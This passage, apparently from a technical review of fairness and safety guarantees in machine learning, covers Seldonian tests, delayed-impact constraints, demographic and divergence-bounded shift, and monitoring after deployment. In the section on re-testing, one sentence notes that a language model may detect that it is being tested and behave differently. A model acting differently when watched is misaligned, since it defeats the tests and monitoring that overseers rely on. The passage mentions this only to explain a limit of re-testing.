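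| M, men's approval rate | 60% | 56.5% to 63.5% |
| W/M | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.05 |
| M/W | 1.07 | 0.95 to 1.21 |
| The smaller ratio | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.05 |
| g | −0.13 | −0.25 to −0.03 |

The upper end for g is below zero, so the candidate passes. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin on each rate is 4.7 percentage points, so the ratio W/M could be as low as 0.793. The upper end for g is then 0.007, so the algorithm returns NSF.

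The method's generality makes it conservative. Its lower bound on W/M combines the lowest plausible rate for women with the highest plausible rate for men, though both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once. If the model approves 600 of the men, it has to approve at least 544 of the women to pass, although the four-fifths limit is 480. A t-test on 0.8M − W would require only about 514, so an expert who rearranges the formula this way can certify models that the general method rejects.

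### How the bound loosens

Each additional term widens the final interval. The next table assumes that the terms are error rates of about 20%, each measured on 1,000 records, with δ at 5% and all intervals two-sided t-intervals. Equalised odds, in the third row, limits the sum of the gaps between groups in false-positive and false-negative rates.

| Terms in g | Example | Margin on each term | Margin on g |
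|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one error rate | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 2 | gap between two groups | 2.8 points | 5.7 points |
| 4 | equalised odds | 3.2 points | 12.6 points |
| 8 | equalised odds by sex plus equalised odds by race | 3.5 points | 27.7 points |

Most of the loss arises because interval arithmetic adds the margins, as if every estimate erred in the worst direction. Dividing δ among more terms contributes little. With a limit of 10 points on equalised odds, a model would fail even if the two groups' measured error rates were identical, and it would need about 1,600 records per term to pass. The bank could reduce the loss by entering the sex and race rules as two separate constraints, because each would have only four terms.

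Giguere also notes that the method ignores relationships between terms. If one term is always the negative of another, their sum is exactly zero, but the method still gives it an interval of positive width. For a similar reason, equivalent formulas can give different bounds. The shortfall in women's approvals relative to men's can be written as 1 − W/M or (M − W)/M. In the example above, the upper bound is 17% for the first version and 19% for the second, because the second uses M's highest value in the numerator and its lowest in the denominator. Both bounds are valid, but a user who doesn't know this could get an unnecessary refusal.

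*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) criticises RobinHood because its results may be too conservative and its search procedure scales poorly to large, high-dimensional datasets. The calculations above support the first criticism. The second concerns how RobinHood searches for a candidate, and a designer can change that search without changing the intervals.

### Do the bounds hold?

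Giguere tested this on records of 5,278 people with criminal convictions, published by the news organisation ProPublica. Giguere treated these people as the whole population, so the true value of g was known exactly. Giguere trained one logistic regression model to predict who would reoffend, then drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 records each. For each sample, the interface computed a bound on g with δ = 5%. Giguere repeated this for five fairness definitions, including the four-fifths rule and equalised odds.

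For every definition, at least 95% of the bounds were above the true value, with both Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test. The t-test bounds were tighter, but both kinds were loose for equalised odds. This confirms that the intervals and the parser work together as the proof requires. It is a modest check because the model was fixed in advance and very loose bounds would pass. It also doesn't measure how often a good model would pass the safety test.

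### The interface as software

The Seldonian Toolkit lets users type such definitions as short strings. In Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, the four-fifths rule reads

0.8 - min((PR | [M])/(PR | [F]), (PR | [F])/(PR | [M])).

PR is the positive rate, the share of people for whom the model predicts 1. The letters in square brackets select men or women. A user can also combine attributes, for example to limit the false-positive rate among women of one race. Hoag and colleagues describe a graphical version in which the user drags blocks into place or starts from one of five ready-made fairness definitions.

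The software avoids some of the waste in the basic method. According to the Seldonian Toolkit documentation page *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree*, a term that appears twice in a formula gets only one share of δ. The software also skips any upper or lower bound that the final answer doesn't need. The user can divide δ unequally, provided they choose the shares before seeing the safety data. This helps when one group is small and its interval is therefore wide.

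Some expert work remains, including preparing the data and choosing a model. Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* states that the model cannot be a random forest or another method without a fixed set of parameters. Seldonian ML suggests adjusting training settings, such as learning rates, when the algorithm keeps returning NSF. This is harmless while the user looks only at the candidate data. But a non-expert could easily miss the need for new safety data after a failed test, which UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* mentions only in a list of open problems. Hoag and colleagues report that six groups of computer science graduate students were trying out the toolkit, but this is little evidence of how compliance officers would manage.

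### Labels in place of formulas

Some harms are hard to write as a formula. Hoag and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger. Anyone watching could see this was wrong, but few people could define the harm in terms of the robot's movements.

For such cases, the user can label outcomes. A medical researcher might look through past records of blood sugar and mark those in which it fell too low. If U is the event that a marked outcome occurs, the constraint is

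g(θ) = Pr(U | θ) − Pr(U | θ_current),

so the new insulin controller must not cause low blood sugar more often than the current one. The researcher doesn't need to know which settings of the pump cause the problem.

How much the user has to label depends on the task. UMass Amherst explains that when a system learns to choose actions, the user has to label only what happened. The algorithm then estimates statistically what would have happened under the new controller. A classifier may require a label for every prediction it could make about each person. A model that predicts a number has infinitely many possible outputs, so the user has to supply a rule that labels them.

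### Effects that appear later

A loan can also do harm long after the decision, for example by leaving a customer deeper in debt. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* deals with such effects in an algorithm called ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness). Its constraint is

g(θ) = τ − E[I | C],

where I is a later outcome for which higher values are better, such as an applicant's savings rate after two years. The bank might require that average savings among a disadvantaged group be at least as high as under its existing classifier.

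The bank has seen only the outcomes of its old decisions, so ELF reweights them, much as conformal policy control does. Suppose the old classifier approved 20% of a certain kind of applicant at random, and the new one would approve 60%. Each approved applicant in the records then counts as three, and each rejected one as half. If approved applicants went on to save 8% of their income and rejected ones 5%, the estimated average rises from 5.6% to 6.8%.

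The assumptions are also similar. The old classifier must sometimes have made each decision that the new one might make, so a bank that always rejected people with no savings cannot use ELF to learn what a loan would do for them. Conditions must also have stayed the same since the bank collected the data, which is a strong assumption when the outcome takes years to appear.

The paper tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States, with a model that predicted who would find full-time work. The later outcome was simulated. In the main experiment, it was 0.9 times the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for none) plus a small random amount. Two constraints, one for White youth and one for Black youth, required the group's average outcome to be no worse than under the existing classifier. With δ at 10% for each constraint, none of the models that ELF returned in 500 trials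 broke either one. Methods that enforced ordinary fairness definitions always broke the constraint for Black youth and often or always broke the one for White youth.

The comparison is less striking because the other methods were not given ELF's constraints, which, under that formula, essentially require the model to predict a job at least as often as before in each group. It still shows that a model can satisfy a respectable fairness definition and make people worse off by another measure. ELF's guarantee reduced its accuracy, which was 83% with 1,000 records, compared with over 90% for the other methods. ELF returned no models with fewer than 1,000 records, and returned a model in 91% of trials with 4,096.

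### Which definitions each kind of method can enforce

| Definition of safety | Empirically safe methods | Guarantees for a definition fixed in advance | Guarantees for the user's own definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single error rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difference between groups | Yes | Yes, for example by pairing records | Yes |
| Ratio between groups | Yes, often through a substitute | Yes, if the ratio can be rewritten as a linear constraint | Yes, if the denominators are clearly above zero |
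| Individual fairness | As a penalty on pairs of people | For every pair, if the model's form ensures it | On average over pairs, with an added term |
| Delayed effects | If the user can estimate the effect | If the effect follows a known formula | Yes, with records of past outcomes |
| Worst-case or tail harm | Yes, as an average over the worst cases | With a bound designed for the tail | With a special term for the tail |
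| Never in any single case | No assurance | Yes, with enough knowledge of the system | No |

"Yes" in the first column means only that the method can train towards the definition. In the other columns, it means that a proof exists under the method's assumptions.

Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar predictions. The requirement applies to every pair of people, so a designer cannot express it as an average. The designer could add a term for the share of random pairs that the model treats too differently, but even if that share is low, the model could still treat some pairs too differently. In simple cases, a hard constraint can cover every pair. For example, if a risk score is a weighted sum and the designer limits the weights, two applicants with nearly the same features always get nearly the same score.

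Tail harm is how bad the worst cases are. One measure of it is the conditional value at risk, such as the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. Giguere recommends treating this measure as a special term with its own confidence interval, and Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.CVaRSQeBaseNode* describes such a term for squared prediction errors. The interface also accepts a variance written as the average of the squares minus the square of the average, although Giguere says that it cannot express a variance, because a variance is an average that contains another average.

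A method that relies only on a sample cannot guarantee that harm will never occur, because a valid upper bound on harm stays above zero even if the sample contains none. A user who sets the tolerance to zero will therefore always get NSF, and would need a hard constraint and reliable knowledge of the system instead.

### Definitions that conflict

A flexible interface lets users set requirements that no model can meet together. Suppose 40% of loan applicants in one group and 20% in another would default. A model flags 80% of those who would default and 10% of those who would repay in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds exactly. Out of 1,000 applicants in the first group, it flags 320 who would default and 60 who would repay, so 84% of those flagged would default. Out of 1,000 in the second group, it flags 160 and 80, so 67% would default. If the bank also requires this percentage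 to be the same in both groups, no model can meet both requirements exactly unless it flags nobody who would repay or nobody who would default.

One reviewer of the RobinHood paper cites such impossibility results and points out that the algorithm does not remove them (NeurIPS, *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, 2019). UMass Amherst explains that the framework returns NSF in such cases. This is better than silently dropping one of the requirements, but the framework doesn't explain why it returned NSF, which is a serious drawback here and which UMass Amherst lists as an open problem. Until this problem has a solution, a bank might spend years collecting data for a model that cannot exist. Looser tolerances can resolve the conflict. In the example, allowing a gap of 20 percentage points in the reliability of flags would be enough, given sufficient data.

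Conversely, another reviewer objects that some definitions are too easy to satisfy. Random decisions treat all groups alike, so the reviewer asks why the algorithm should return NSF when it could return a random policy. In Seldonian ML's loan experiments, a classifier that flagged people by coin toss never violated the fairness constraint. Such a model is useless to a lender, but a user can rule it out by adding a performance constraint. The ELF experiments, for example, required at least 75% accuracy.

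### Mistaken definitions

The algorithm enforces the user's definition even if it is a bad one. Seldonian ML's loan tutorial requires the ratio between the positive rates of men and women to be at least 0.9, but "positive" there means "bad risk", so the rule compares rejection rates. A lender that flags 73% of men and 80% of women as bad risks meets this limit, but it approves 27% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.74, which fails the legal test. The tutorial warns that its definitions may not be the right ones to use in reality.

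Experts make such mistakes too. *Constructing Constraint Objectives for Common Fairness Definitions* gives a formula for equalised odds that compares women's false-positive rate with men's true-positive rate, and vice versa. Under this formula, a perfect classifier is as unfair as possible and a coin toss is perfectly fair. Giguere's dissertation uses the same expression for a false-positive rate in one place and a false-negative rate in another. These are probably slips of notation, but software that implemented the formulas as written would enforce the wrong constraint with high confidence.

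The framework lets the user choose the definition because the right one depends on the application. A short formula is at least easier for a lawyer or regulator to check than a penalty weight. It is also easy to replace, which Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, on facial recognition, presents as an advantage if new regulations require a different definition. But the first NeurIPS reviewer objects to calling the resulting models "fair", because fairness also depends on how people build and use a model. On this view, which seems right, the guarantee covers a statistical property that somebody has judged relevant. ELF's designers add that an adversary could use their method to enforce bias.

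### Harms nobody wrote down

No constraint covers a harm that nobody thought of. Labelling past cases helps a little, because a reviewer may recognise a problem they would not have predicted, but it cannot help with harms that are absent from the records.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes an algorithm that converts personal data into a form that other people can use to train their own models. With probability at least 1 − δ, even the most unfair model they can build from the converted data satisfies a fairness limit. Whoever releases the data therefore doesn't have to foresee every later use, but somebody still has to choose the definition of fairness in advance.

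When the bank learns of a new harm, it can add a constraint and retrain the model, but it needs safety data that record the harm. If it never tracked customers after they received a loan, it cannot test a limit on their later debt until it has collected several years of new records.

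## Practical methods whose guarantees allow for change after deployment

Even with the right constraint, a safety test covers only the population that the bank's records describe. Suppose applicants belong to two groups, A and B, and the model flags 10% of the good applicants (those who would repay) in group A and 40% in group B. The good applicants in the records are 80% A and 20% B, so the overall false-positive rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. With 1,000 good applicants in the safety data, the t-test's upper bound is about 17.9%, which is below the limit of 20%, so the model passes.

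Then the bank opens branches in a new region, where good applicants are split evenly between the two groups. The model's false-positive rate within each group is unchanged, but its overall rate is now 25%. The overall rate is 10% plus 30% times B's share of good applicants, so it exceeds the limit when that share is above one third.

Giguere and colleagues write g′ for the constraint function after deployment. The Seldonian formula limits the probability that g is above zero, but it does not include g′. Even a million records from the old population would only make the bank more certain of the 16% figure, which no longer applies. A guarantee for the new population needs an assumption that connects it to the old one. Without that assumption, every new applicant might resemble the people the model misjudges. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*,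 warns that the error can be arbitrarily large if a system mostly handles cases that its training data covered poorly.

### Kinds of shift

Researchers classify shifts by what stays the same. In the table, X stands for an applicant's features, Y for the label (good or bad risk) and T for the group.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How common each X is | Pr(Y given X) | More applicants have short work histories, but such applicants repay as often as before |
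| Label | How common each Y is | Pr(X given Y) | More bad risks apply, but they look like earlier bad risks |
| Demographic | How common each T is | Pr(X, Y given T) | Group B grows from 20% to 50% of applicants |
| General | Possibly everything | Nothing in particular | A recession changes who applies and who repays |

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) applies the table's definitions of covariate and label shift within each group. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) credits the term "demographic shift" to Giguere and colleagues. Giguere and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in the labels of people whose features have not changed, so readers need to check how each paper defines "label shift".

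Some constraints still hold after some shifts without any special method. The bank's false-positive rate depends only on what good applicants look like, so a label shift leaves it unchanged, although the model's accuracy may fall. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* makes a similar point about its limit on group disparity, which does not involve labels. It leaves changes in the features or the groups to future work.

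### Reweighting the groups

Giguere and colleagues developed Shifty, a family of algorithms for demographic shift. A Shifty algorithm keeps the Seldonian design, but its safety test bounds g′ instead of g and uses no data from deployment. The user names the attribute T whose proportions may change. T can differ from the attribute in the fairness constraint. For example, a user might limit the gap between men and women while the mix of races changes.

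The method assumes that the proportions of the groups change after deployment but the distribution within each group stays the same. That is, Pr(X′, Y′, S′ | T′ = t) = Pr(X, Y, S | T = t) for every group t, where primes mark quantities after deployment and S is the attribute used to judge fairness.

The harm is again an average of H over the cases that meet a condition C, here the good applicants. To derive the method, first split the average after deployment by group:

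E[H′ | C′] = Σₜ E[H′ | C′, T′ = t] · Pr(T′ = t | C′).

Since nothing changes within a group, E[H | C, T = t] can replace the first factor, and the bank can estimate that from its records. Multiplying and dividing each term by Pr(T = t | C) then gives

E[H′ | C′] = E[φ(T) · H | C], where φ(t) = Pr(T′ = t | C′) / Pr(T = t | C).

The weight φ(t) is the group's new share of the good applicants divided by its old share. For group A it is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and for group B it is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 1,000 good applicants in the safety data include 80 flagged members of A and 80 flagged members of B. The weighted average is (80 × 0.625 + 80 × 2.5)/1,000 = 25%, which matches the rate in the new region even though the bank has no records from there.

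A bank is more likely to know the mix of all applicants than the mix of good ones, so the algorithm calculates the second from the first. If 90% of applicants in group A and 60% in group B would repay, and the groups apply in equal numbers, the good applicants are 60% A and 40% B. The weights are then 0.75 for A and 2 for B, and the false-positive rate is 22%.

The safety test treats the weighted values as ordinary data and computes an upper bound on their average. Weighting widens the margin because each flag in group B now counts as 2.5 flags. In the 50/50 example, the t-test's margin grows from 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points. The version in Giguere's dissertation that uses Hoeffding's inequality has a larger increase, from 3.9 to 9.7 points, because the weighted values range from 0 to 2.5.

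### When the new mix is uncertain

Few users know the future mix exactly. Shifty therefore also accepts an interval for each group's share. It computes the upper bound for every mix q that the intervals allow and uses the largest:

U = max over q of U(q).

Using the largest bound is valid because the true mix is one of those considered. The bound for the true mix holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the largest bound is at least as high. The algorithm doesn't have to divide δ among the mixes, since only the bound for the true mix has to hold.

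If the bank expects group B to make up 15% to 30% of good applicants, the bound in the example is largest when the share is 30%. The model's true rate there is 19%, which is safe. But the margin with 1,000 cases is 2.4 points, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found. It would need about 5,600 good applicants to accept this model.

For definitions with several terms, such as the four-fifths rule, Giguere computes the lowest and highest bounds for each term separately and then combines them with interval arithmetic. This makes the method even more cautious, because the test may combine the women's approval rate under one mix with the men's approval rate under another, although only one mix can occur.

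Candidate training also accounts for the intervals by adding a penalty when the largest bound is above zero. Giguere and colleagues say the rest of the objective estimates the worst-case error over the possible mixes, but their formula takes the smallest error, which is the best case. Like any fault in candidate training, this can reduce accuracy but not safety.

### Making the mix irrelevant

A bank that cannot specify an interval could require the limit to hold in each group. If the false-positive rate is at most 20% in both A and B, it is at most 20% in any mixture of the two. The interface for user-defined constraints already allows per-group limits. The model in the example would fail, however, because its rate in group B is 40%.

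*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) equates fairness between two groups, meaning equal rates of positive predictions, with stability of the overall rate under demographic shift. If only the mix of the groups changes, the overall rate changes linearly with one group's share, and the slope is the difference between the groups' rates. The overall rate therefore stays constant exactly when the two groups' rates are equal.

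Their method trains many classifiers on differently weighted versions of the data and combines them so that the overall rate of positive predictions, or of correct positive predictions, stays close to a chosen target across a wide range of group mixes. The user doesn't need to predict which mix will occur. The guarantee limits how far the rate can drift from the target. For example, suppose group shares range evenly from 10% to 90% and the combined model may deviate from the target by 2 percentage points on average (as a root mean square). Under the theorem, the rate could then be off by up to about 5.5 points at the ends of the range, plus sampling error. The method controls only these two kinds of rate, whereas Shifty accepts the user's own definition of harm.

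### What can break Shifty's guarantee

Shifty's guarantee held in the paper's experiments, where the researchers controlled the shift so that it met the assumptions. A bank cannot control the shift, and the guarantee can fail in several ways.

If a group is missing from the training data, computing its weight requires division by zero, and no reweighting can show how the model treats that group. The theorem as printed requires only that each group's probability be at least zero, which is always true, so the intended condition must be greater than zero. Rare groups are also a problem. If B makes up 1% of the records and 50% of future applicants, each of its members counts 50 times. Among 1,000 good applicants, about ten belong to B. Even if the model flags 20% of the group, there is an 11% chance that it flags none of those ten, and the t-test would then be run as if half of the future population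 had no false positives.

Behaviour may also change within a group. If a recession raises the false-positive rate in group B from 40% to 50%, the overall rate is 22% when B's share is 30%, even though that share is inside the bank's interval. Taturyan and colleagues found signs of such changes in US census data when they trained income classifiers on data from California and tested them on 11 other states with different racial compositions. Their method stayed closer to its target than the alternatives, but its results still varied somewhat, which they attribute partly to shifts that do not exactly follow the method's assumption.

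The interval may also be wrong. If B's share reaches 40% when the bank allowed for at most 30%, the overall rate is again 22%, even though nothing has changed within the groups.

Finally, the proof treats the quantities that determine the weights as known, but the bank has to estimate them from its training data. In the example with equal numbers of applicants, suppose the bank estimated that 60% of group B would repay, but the true figure is 70%. The true false-positive rate is then 23.1%, not 22%. Giguere suggests covering this error with a second set of intervals, for the proportions in the training data, and maximising over both sets, which would widen the bound further.

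### Limits on the total amount of change

Sometimes the user cannot name any group that explains the change. Giguere's example is a new camera that alters images in ways that are hard to describe. The dissertation therefore also provides a guarantee for any shift up to a given size, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the training distribution and Q the distribution after deployment, then for discrete data

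KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) ln(Q(z)/P(z)),

where the sum runs over all possible cases z. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as Q favours cases that are rare under P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The method builds on a known theorem about how far an average can move. If the divergence is at most ε, then

E[h(Z′)] ≤ E[h(Z)] + min over c > 0 of (ε + Λ(c))/c.

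Here h is the harm in a single case, and Λ(c), the logarithm of the average of exp(c(h(Z) − E[h(Z)])), describes how spread out the harm is. The theorem requires knowing the exact training distribution. Giguere removes this requirement by assuming that h takes only a few values. The algorithm then uses the worst distribution over those values whose average is at most the ordinary upper confidence bound.

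For a yes-or-no harm, this becomes a calculation with two numbers. Let u be the ordinary upper bound from the safety test. The new bound is the largest rate r for which

r ln(r/u) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − u)) ≤ ε.

With u = 5% and ε = 0.05 nats, r is about 13%. The table gives the results for other values.

| Upper bound before the shift | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.182 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.4% | 13.2% | 22.6% |
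| 1% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 5.8% |

The same divergence can increase the rate of a rare harm by a larger factor than that of a common one. A divergence of 0.05 nats can multiply a rate of 5% by less than three, but a rate of 0.1% by 23. To allow for this divergence, a bank with a 10% limit needs an ordinary upper bound of at most about 3.1%. With 1,000 good applicants, the exact binomial test would then accept only about 22 flags instead of 84.

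The bound is conservative because it covers every shift of that size, including one that increases only the harmful cases. Changing the mix of groups from 80/20 to 50/50 gives a divergence of 0.223 nats. A bank that knew the new mix could calculate that the false-positive rate would rise from 16% to 25%. If it knew only the divergence, it would have to allow for a rate of up to 44%.

### How could a user know the divergence?

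Giguere acknowledges that few users could name a sensible limit in nats. The dissertation suggests a more natural condition: no event becomes more than γ times as likely as it was in training, which implies a divergence of at most ln γ. The experiments use γ = 1.2, which gives a limit of 0.182 nats.

The conversion is correct but discards most of the information. If no event becomes more than 1.2 times as likely, a 5% rate of harmful events can rise to at most 6%, whereas the divergence bound allows 22.6%. A user willing to make that assumption would get a much tighter result by multiplying the upper bound by 1.2.

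Past data may help with either number. The bank could compare successive years and assume that the next change will be no larger than the largest so far, but a recession could cause a larger one. A new kind of case is a bigger problem, because the divergence is infinite if Q includes something that P rules out. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists how to bound the degree of shift as an open research question. The proof therefore bounds the harm for a given limit on the shift, but choosing that limit is still largely a matter of judgement.

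### Bounds for a model that already exists

Chen and colleagues ask how unfair a given model could become after a shift, whoever trained it and however they did so. The user sets a separate limit on the change within each group, and the bound is the largest disparity that any distribution within those limits could produce. When this is hard to calculate, a simpler bound may be available:

new disparity ≤ old disparity + Σ (sensitivity to changes in the group × limit on the change in that group).

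Total variation distance can measure change as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A group's approval rate cannot change by more than this distance. If the gap between two groups' approval rates is 3 percentage points and their distributions move by at most 0.02 and 0.04, the gap can grow to at most 9 points.

These bounds complement Shifty, which lets group sizes change but holds behaviour within the groups fixed. The bounds let behaviour within the groups change and use measures of disparity that ignore group sizes. They start from the true disparity on the old population, so a user who has only a sample would first need a confidence bound on that disparity, as in Giguere's method.

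Chen and colleagues tested the theory on census data from US states by applying income classifiers trained on 2014 data to the 2018 population. They report that the bounds were usable in practice even when the simplifying assumptions were only approximately true.

A similar rule applies to the average of losses that range from 0 to 1. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a paper on language models that call software tools, states that if a threshold keeps the expected loss at or below α before a shift, the expected loss afterward is at most α plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. A distance of 0.05 would raise a 10% limit to 15%. The paper notes that this does not certify the loss on shifted data, because the distance is unknown. Recalibrating on labelled cases from the new distribution removes the extra term.

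### Methods that need deployment data

If the bank can see the new applications but doesn't yet know who will repay, it can also, under covariate shift, weight each old record by how much more common its features have become. An algorithm has to estimate these weights for every combination of features. Shifty uses similar weights, but it needs only one per group, and the user supplies the new proportions.

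Lou and Luo (2026) say in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* that guarantees of this kind usually require exact weights, but in practice users have to estimate them. They prove upper and lower bounds on the true risk that depend on the error in the weights and any change in outcomes. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) provides a guarantee that holds throughout as calibration data accumulate, but its extension to shifted data assumes the weights are known. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, large weights may require larger calibration samples.

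An algorithm can also reject new data that differ too much from the training data. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an algorithm that compares certain averages of the new features with their values under the training distribution. If they match, it returns a model with a bound on its error after deployment, and otherwise it rejects the data. When there is no shift, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ. Rejecting the data resembles returning No Solution Found, but the test needs no new labels.

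As Prinster and colleagues explain, conformal policy control accounts only for the shift a system causes by choosing different actions. The weights don't have to be estimated, because the probabilities of those actions are known exactly. If the situations the system faces also change, it may need recalibration. A loan model can cause shifts less directly, since applicants may change their behaviour to suit it. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) studies calibration under this kind of feedback.

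In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-offs of such repairs. They studied classifiers that sort users' requests by intent and answer only when their predictions seem reliable enough. The target was for 90% of answers to be correct. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the share of correct answers fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact proportions raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

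Changes in outcomes were harder to repair. If the correct answers change but the requests look the same, the features contain no information about the shift, so weights based on them can't correct for it. At a shift of 5%, recalibrating on fresh labels brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3% but roughly halved the number of requests answered, and at 10% the recalibrated system answered none.

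A wide safety margin sometimes protects a system from changes it wasn't designed to handle. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, limits how often important content goes missing. It was tested with a limit of 15%, using thresholds calibrated on one dataset and applied to others. The violation rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds were cautious because they came from a high-probability guarantee, and this caution absorbed much of the shift. The results are encouraging but not proof, and the paper still recommends recalibration for each new setting.

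### Monitoring and re-testing

A bank can also monitor the model after release and withdraw it if the harm increases. But if it runs a new test at the 5% level every month, and the tests are independent, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests account for repeated checks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that limits the probability of a false alarm and is designed to shorten the average time to a correct alarm.

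The delay before an alarm matters because the model keeps causing harm until then. Suppose the limit on the false-positive rate is 10% and the true rate rises from 9% to 11%. A single test to distinguish those two rates, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, needs about 1,350 good applicants. Priye and colleagues found that after a 2.5% shift in outcomes, their monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases.

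The bank also never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. To measure false positives at all, it would have to approve a random share of the applicants the model flags and wait to see whether they repay. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that checks unlabelled data for signs of deterioration and is provably resistant to false alarms from harmless shifts. But a method that uses only features cannot detect a change in outcomes if the features stay the same.

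When the bank has enough new labels, the simplest remedy is to repeat the safety test on the newly labelled records. This gives a guarantee for the new population, provided those records did not influence the choice of model. If the bank certifies a new model every year and wants to limit the chance that any of them is unsafe, it has to divide δ among the years, as it would among several candidates. Re-testing also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of a language model that detects that it is being tested.

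### Open-world conditions

All these guarantees assume that the future will differ from the past only in ways someone has described. The National Academies' report covers machines such as self-driving vehicles and industrial robots, which operate in open worlds where new kinds of objects and events keep appearing. According to the report, theory that assumes a fixed distribution breaks down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications". The report also warns that a single model built to withstand every change may be extremely conservative and perform poorly, as the divergence bound illustrates. It recommends research on combining robustness with real-time adaptation, and on continuous evaluation during operation.

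To adapt, a system must notice that something is new. Dietterich says that no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty, and describes an experiment with a network trained to recognise six classes of image. When the network processed images from four other classes, it represented many of them much like familiar ones, so no detector that relied on its internal features could recognise them as new. Training on far more varied data helps but does not solve the problem.

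Dietterich also recommends counting near misses, since they can reveal a new danger before anyone is hurt. They can be hard to recognise. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, a car may record only that it kept the required distance of two metres. To detect the near miss, a monitor would have to predict what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. In this view, a certificate issued before release can only be one part of safety, which also requires the people who run the system to keep redesigning it.

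### What each kind of method assumes about the data

| Kind | Method | Data it uses | What must be true after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirically safe | Penalty or Lagrangian training | Labelled records | No formal condition, but test results are informative only if new cases resemble the test records |
| Guarantee-providing | Hard constraint | None for the guarantee | The designer's knowledge of the model or system is still correct |
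| Guarantee-providing | Chance-constrained programming | The full distribution | The distribution is the one the user specified |
| Guarantee-providing | Seldonian test or conformal calibration | Held-out labelled records | New cases come from the same distribution |
| Practical | Shifty | Labelled records from every group | Nothing changes within groups, and their shares stay in the stated intervals |
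| Practical | Divergence bound | Labelled records | The divergence stays below the stated limit |
| Practical | Reweighting by features | Labelled records and new unlabelled cases | Outcomes for given features are unchanged, and the weights are accurate |

The ordinary Seldonian test is the special case of Shifty in which each interval contains only the group's share in the training data. Widening the intervals therefore weakens the assumption but leads to more refusals. The practical methods still need independent records from the training population, and they also need a forecast from the user.

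Some of these forecasts are easier to check than others. The bank can count this month's applications to check whether group B's share is still inside its interval. To check whether group B's good applicants still resemble earlier ones, it has to wait for repayments. A limit on the divergence between whole populations is harder to check than either.

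## Experiments that compare the three kinds of method

Researchers who generate the data themselves, or who treat an existing dataset as the whole population, know the true value of g for every model, whereas a bank never learns its model's true false-positive rate. The researchers can draw many training sets from that population, run each algorithm on all of them and calculate its failure rate, which is the share of runs that return an unsafe model. If an algorithm's guarantee is valid, its failure rate should be at most δ.

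The group that developed the Seldonian framework ran the field's founding experiments, which date from 2017 to 2022. These experiments use linear and other small models, so they test the statistics of the guarantees more than their usefulness for modern systems. Two outside teams repeated one of the experiments in 2023.

### Simulated job applicants

For the simulated job applicants in the first section, ordinary linear regression over-predicts one group's aptitude and under-predicts the other's, with a gap of 0.67. Thomas and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 on this gap and a δ of 0.05, then ran 2,000 trials with training sets of various sizes. Two of their algorithms were Seldonian and differed mainly in the bound, which came from Hoeffding's inequality in one and Student's t-test in the other.

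The Hoeffding and t-test versions both kept the failure rate below 5%, and the Hoeffding version never returned an unsafe model. But it needed data on about 500,000 applicants before it returned a model more often than not, while the t-test version needed about 1,500.

The range of the data explains much of this difference. If predictions and aptitudes both lie between −3 and 3, an error can be anywhere from −6 to 6, and the difference between two people's errors can be anywhere from −12 to 12, a span of 24. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to that span. With 1,500 applicants, the safety data contain about 600 pairs (one person from each group), and the margin is 1.3, thirteen times the limit. With 500,000 applicants, the margin is 0.07, which is below the limit.

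Thomas and colleagues also tried linear regression with a fixed penalty. One penalty weight brought the average gap to about 0.1, but the algorithm always returns a line, so with small training sets the gap was still often larger. The Seldonian algorithms had a larger squared error than ordinary regression. No safe algorithm could have avoided this, because the most accurate line in this problem is unsafe.

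### Student grades

The next experiment used records of 43,303 Brazilian students. Each algorithm used nine entrance exam scores to predict a student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. The constraint required the average prediction errors for women and men to be within 0.05 of each other, again with δ = 0.05.

| Algorithm | Average error for women minus average error for men |
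|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
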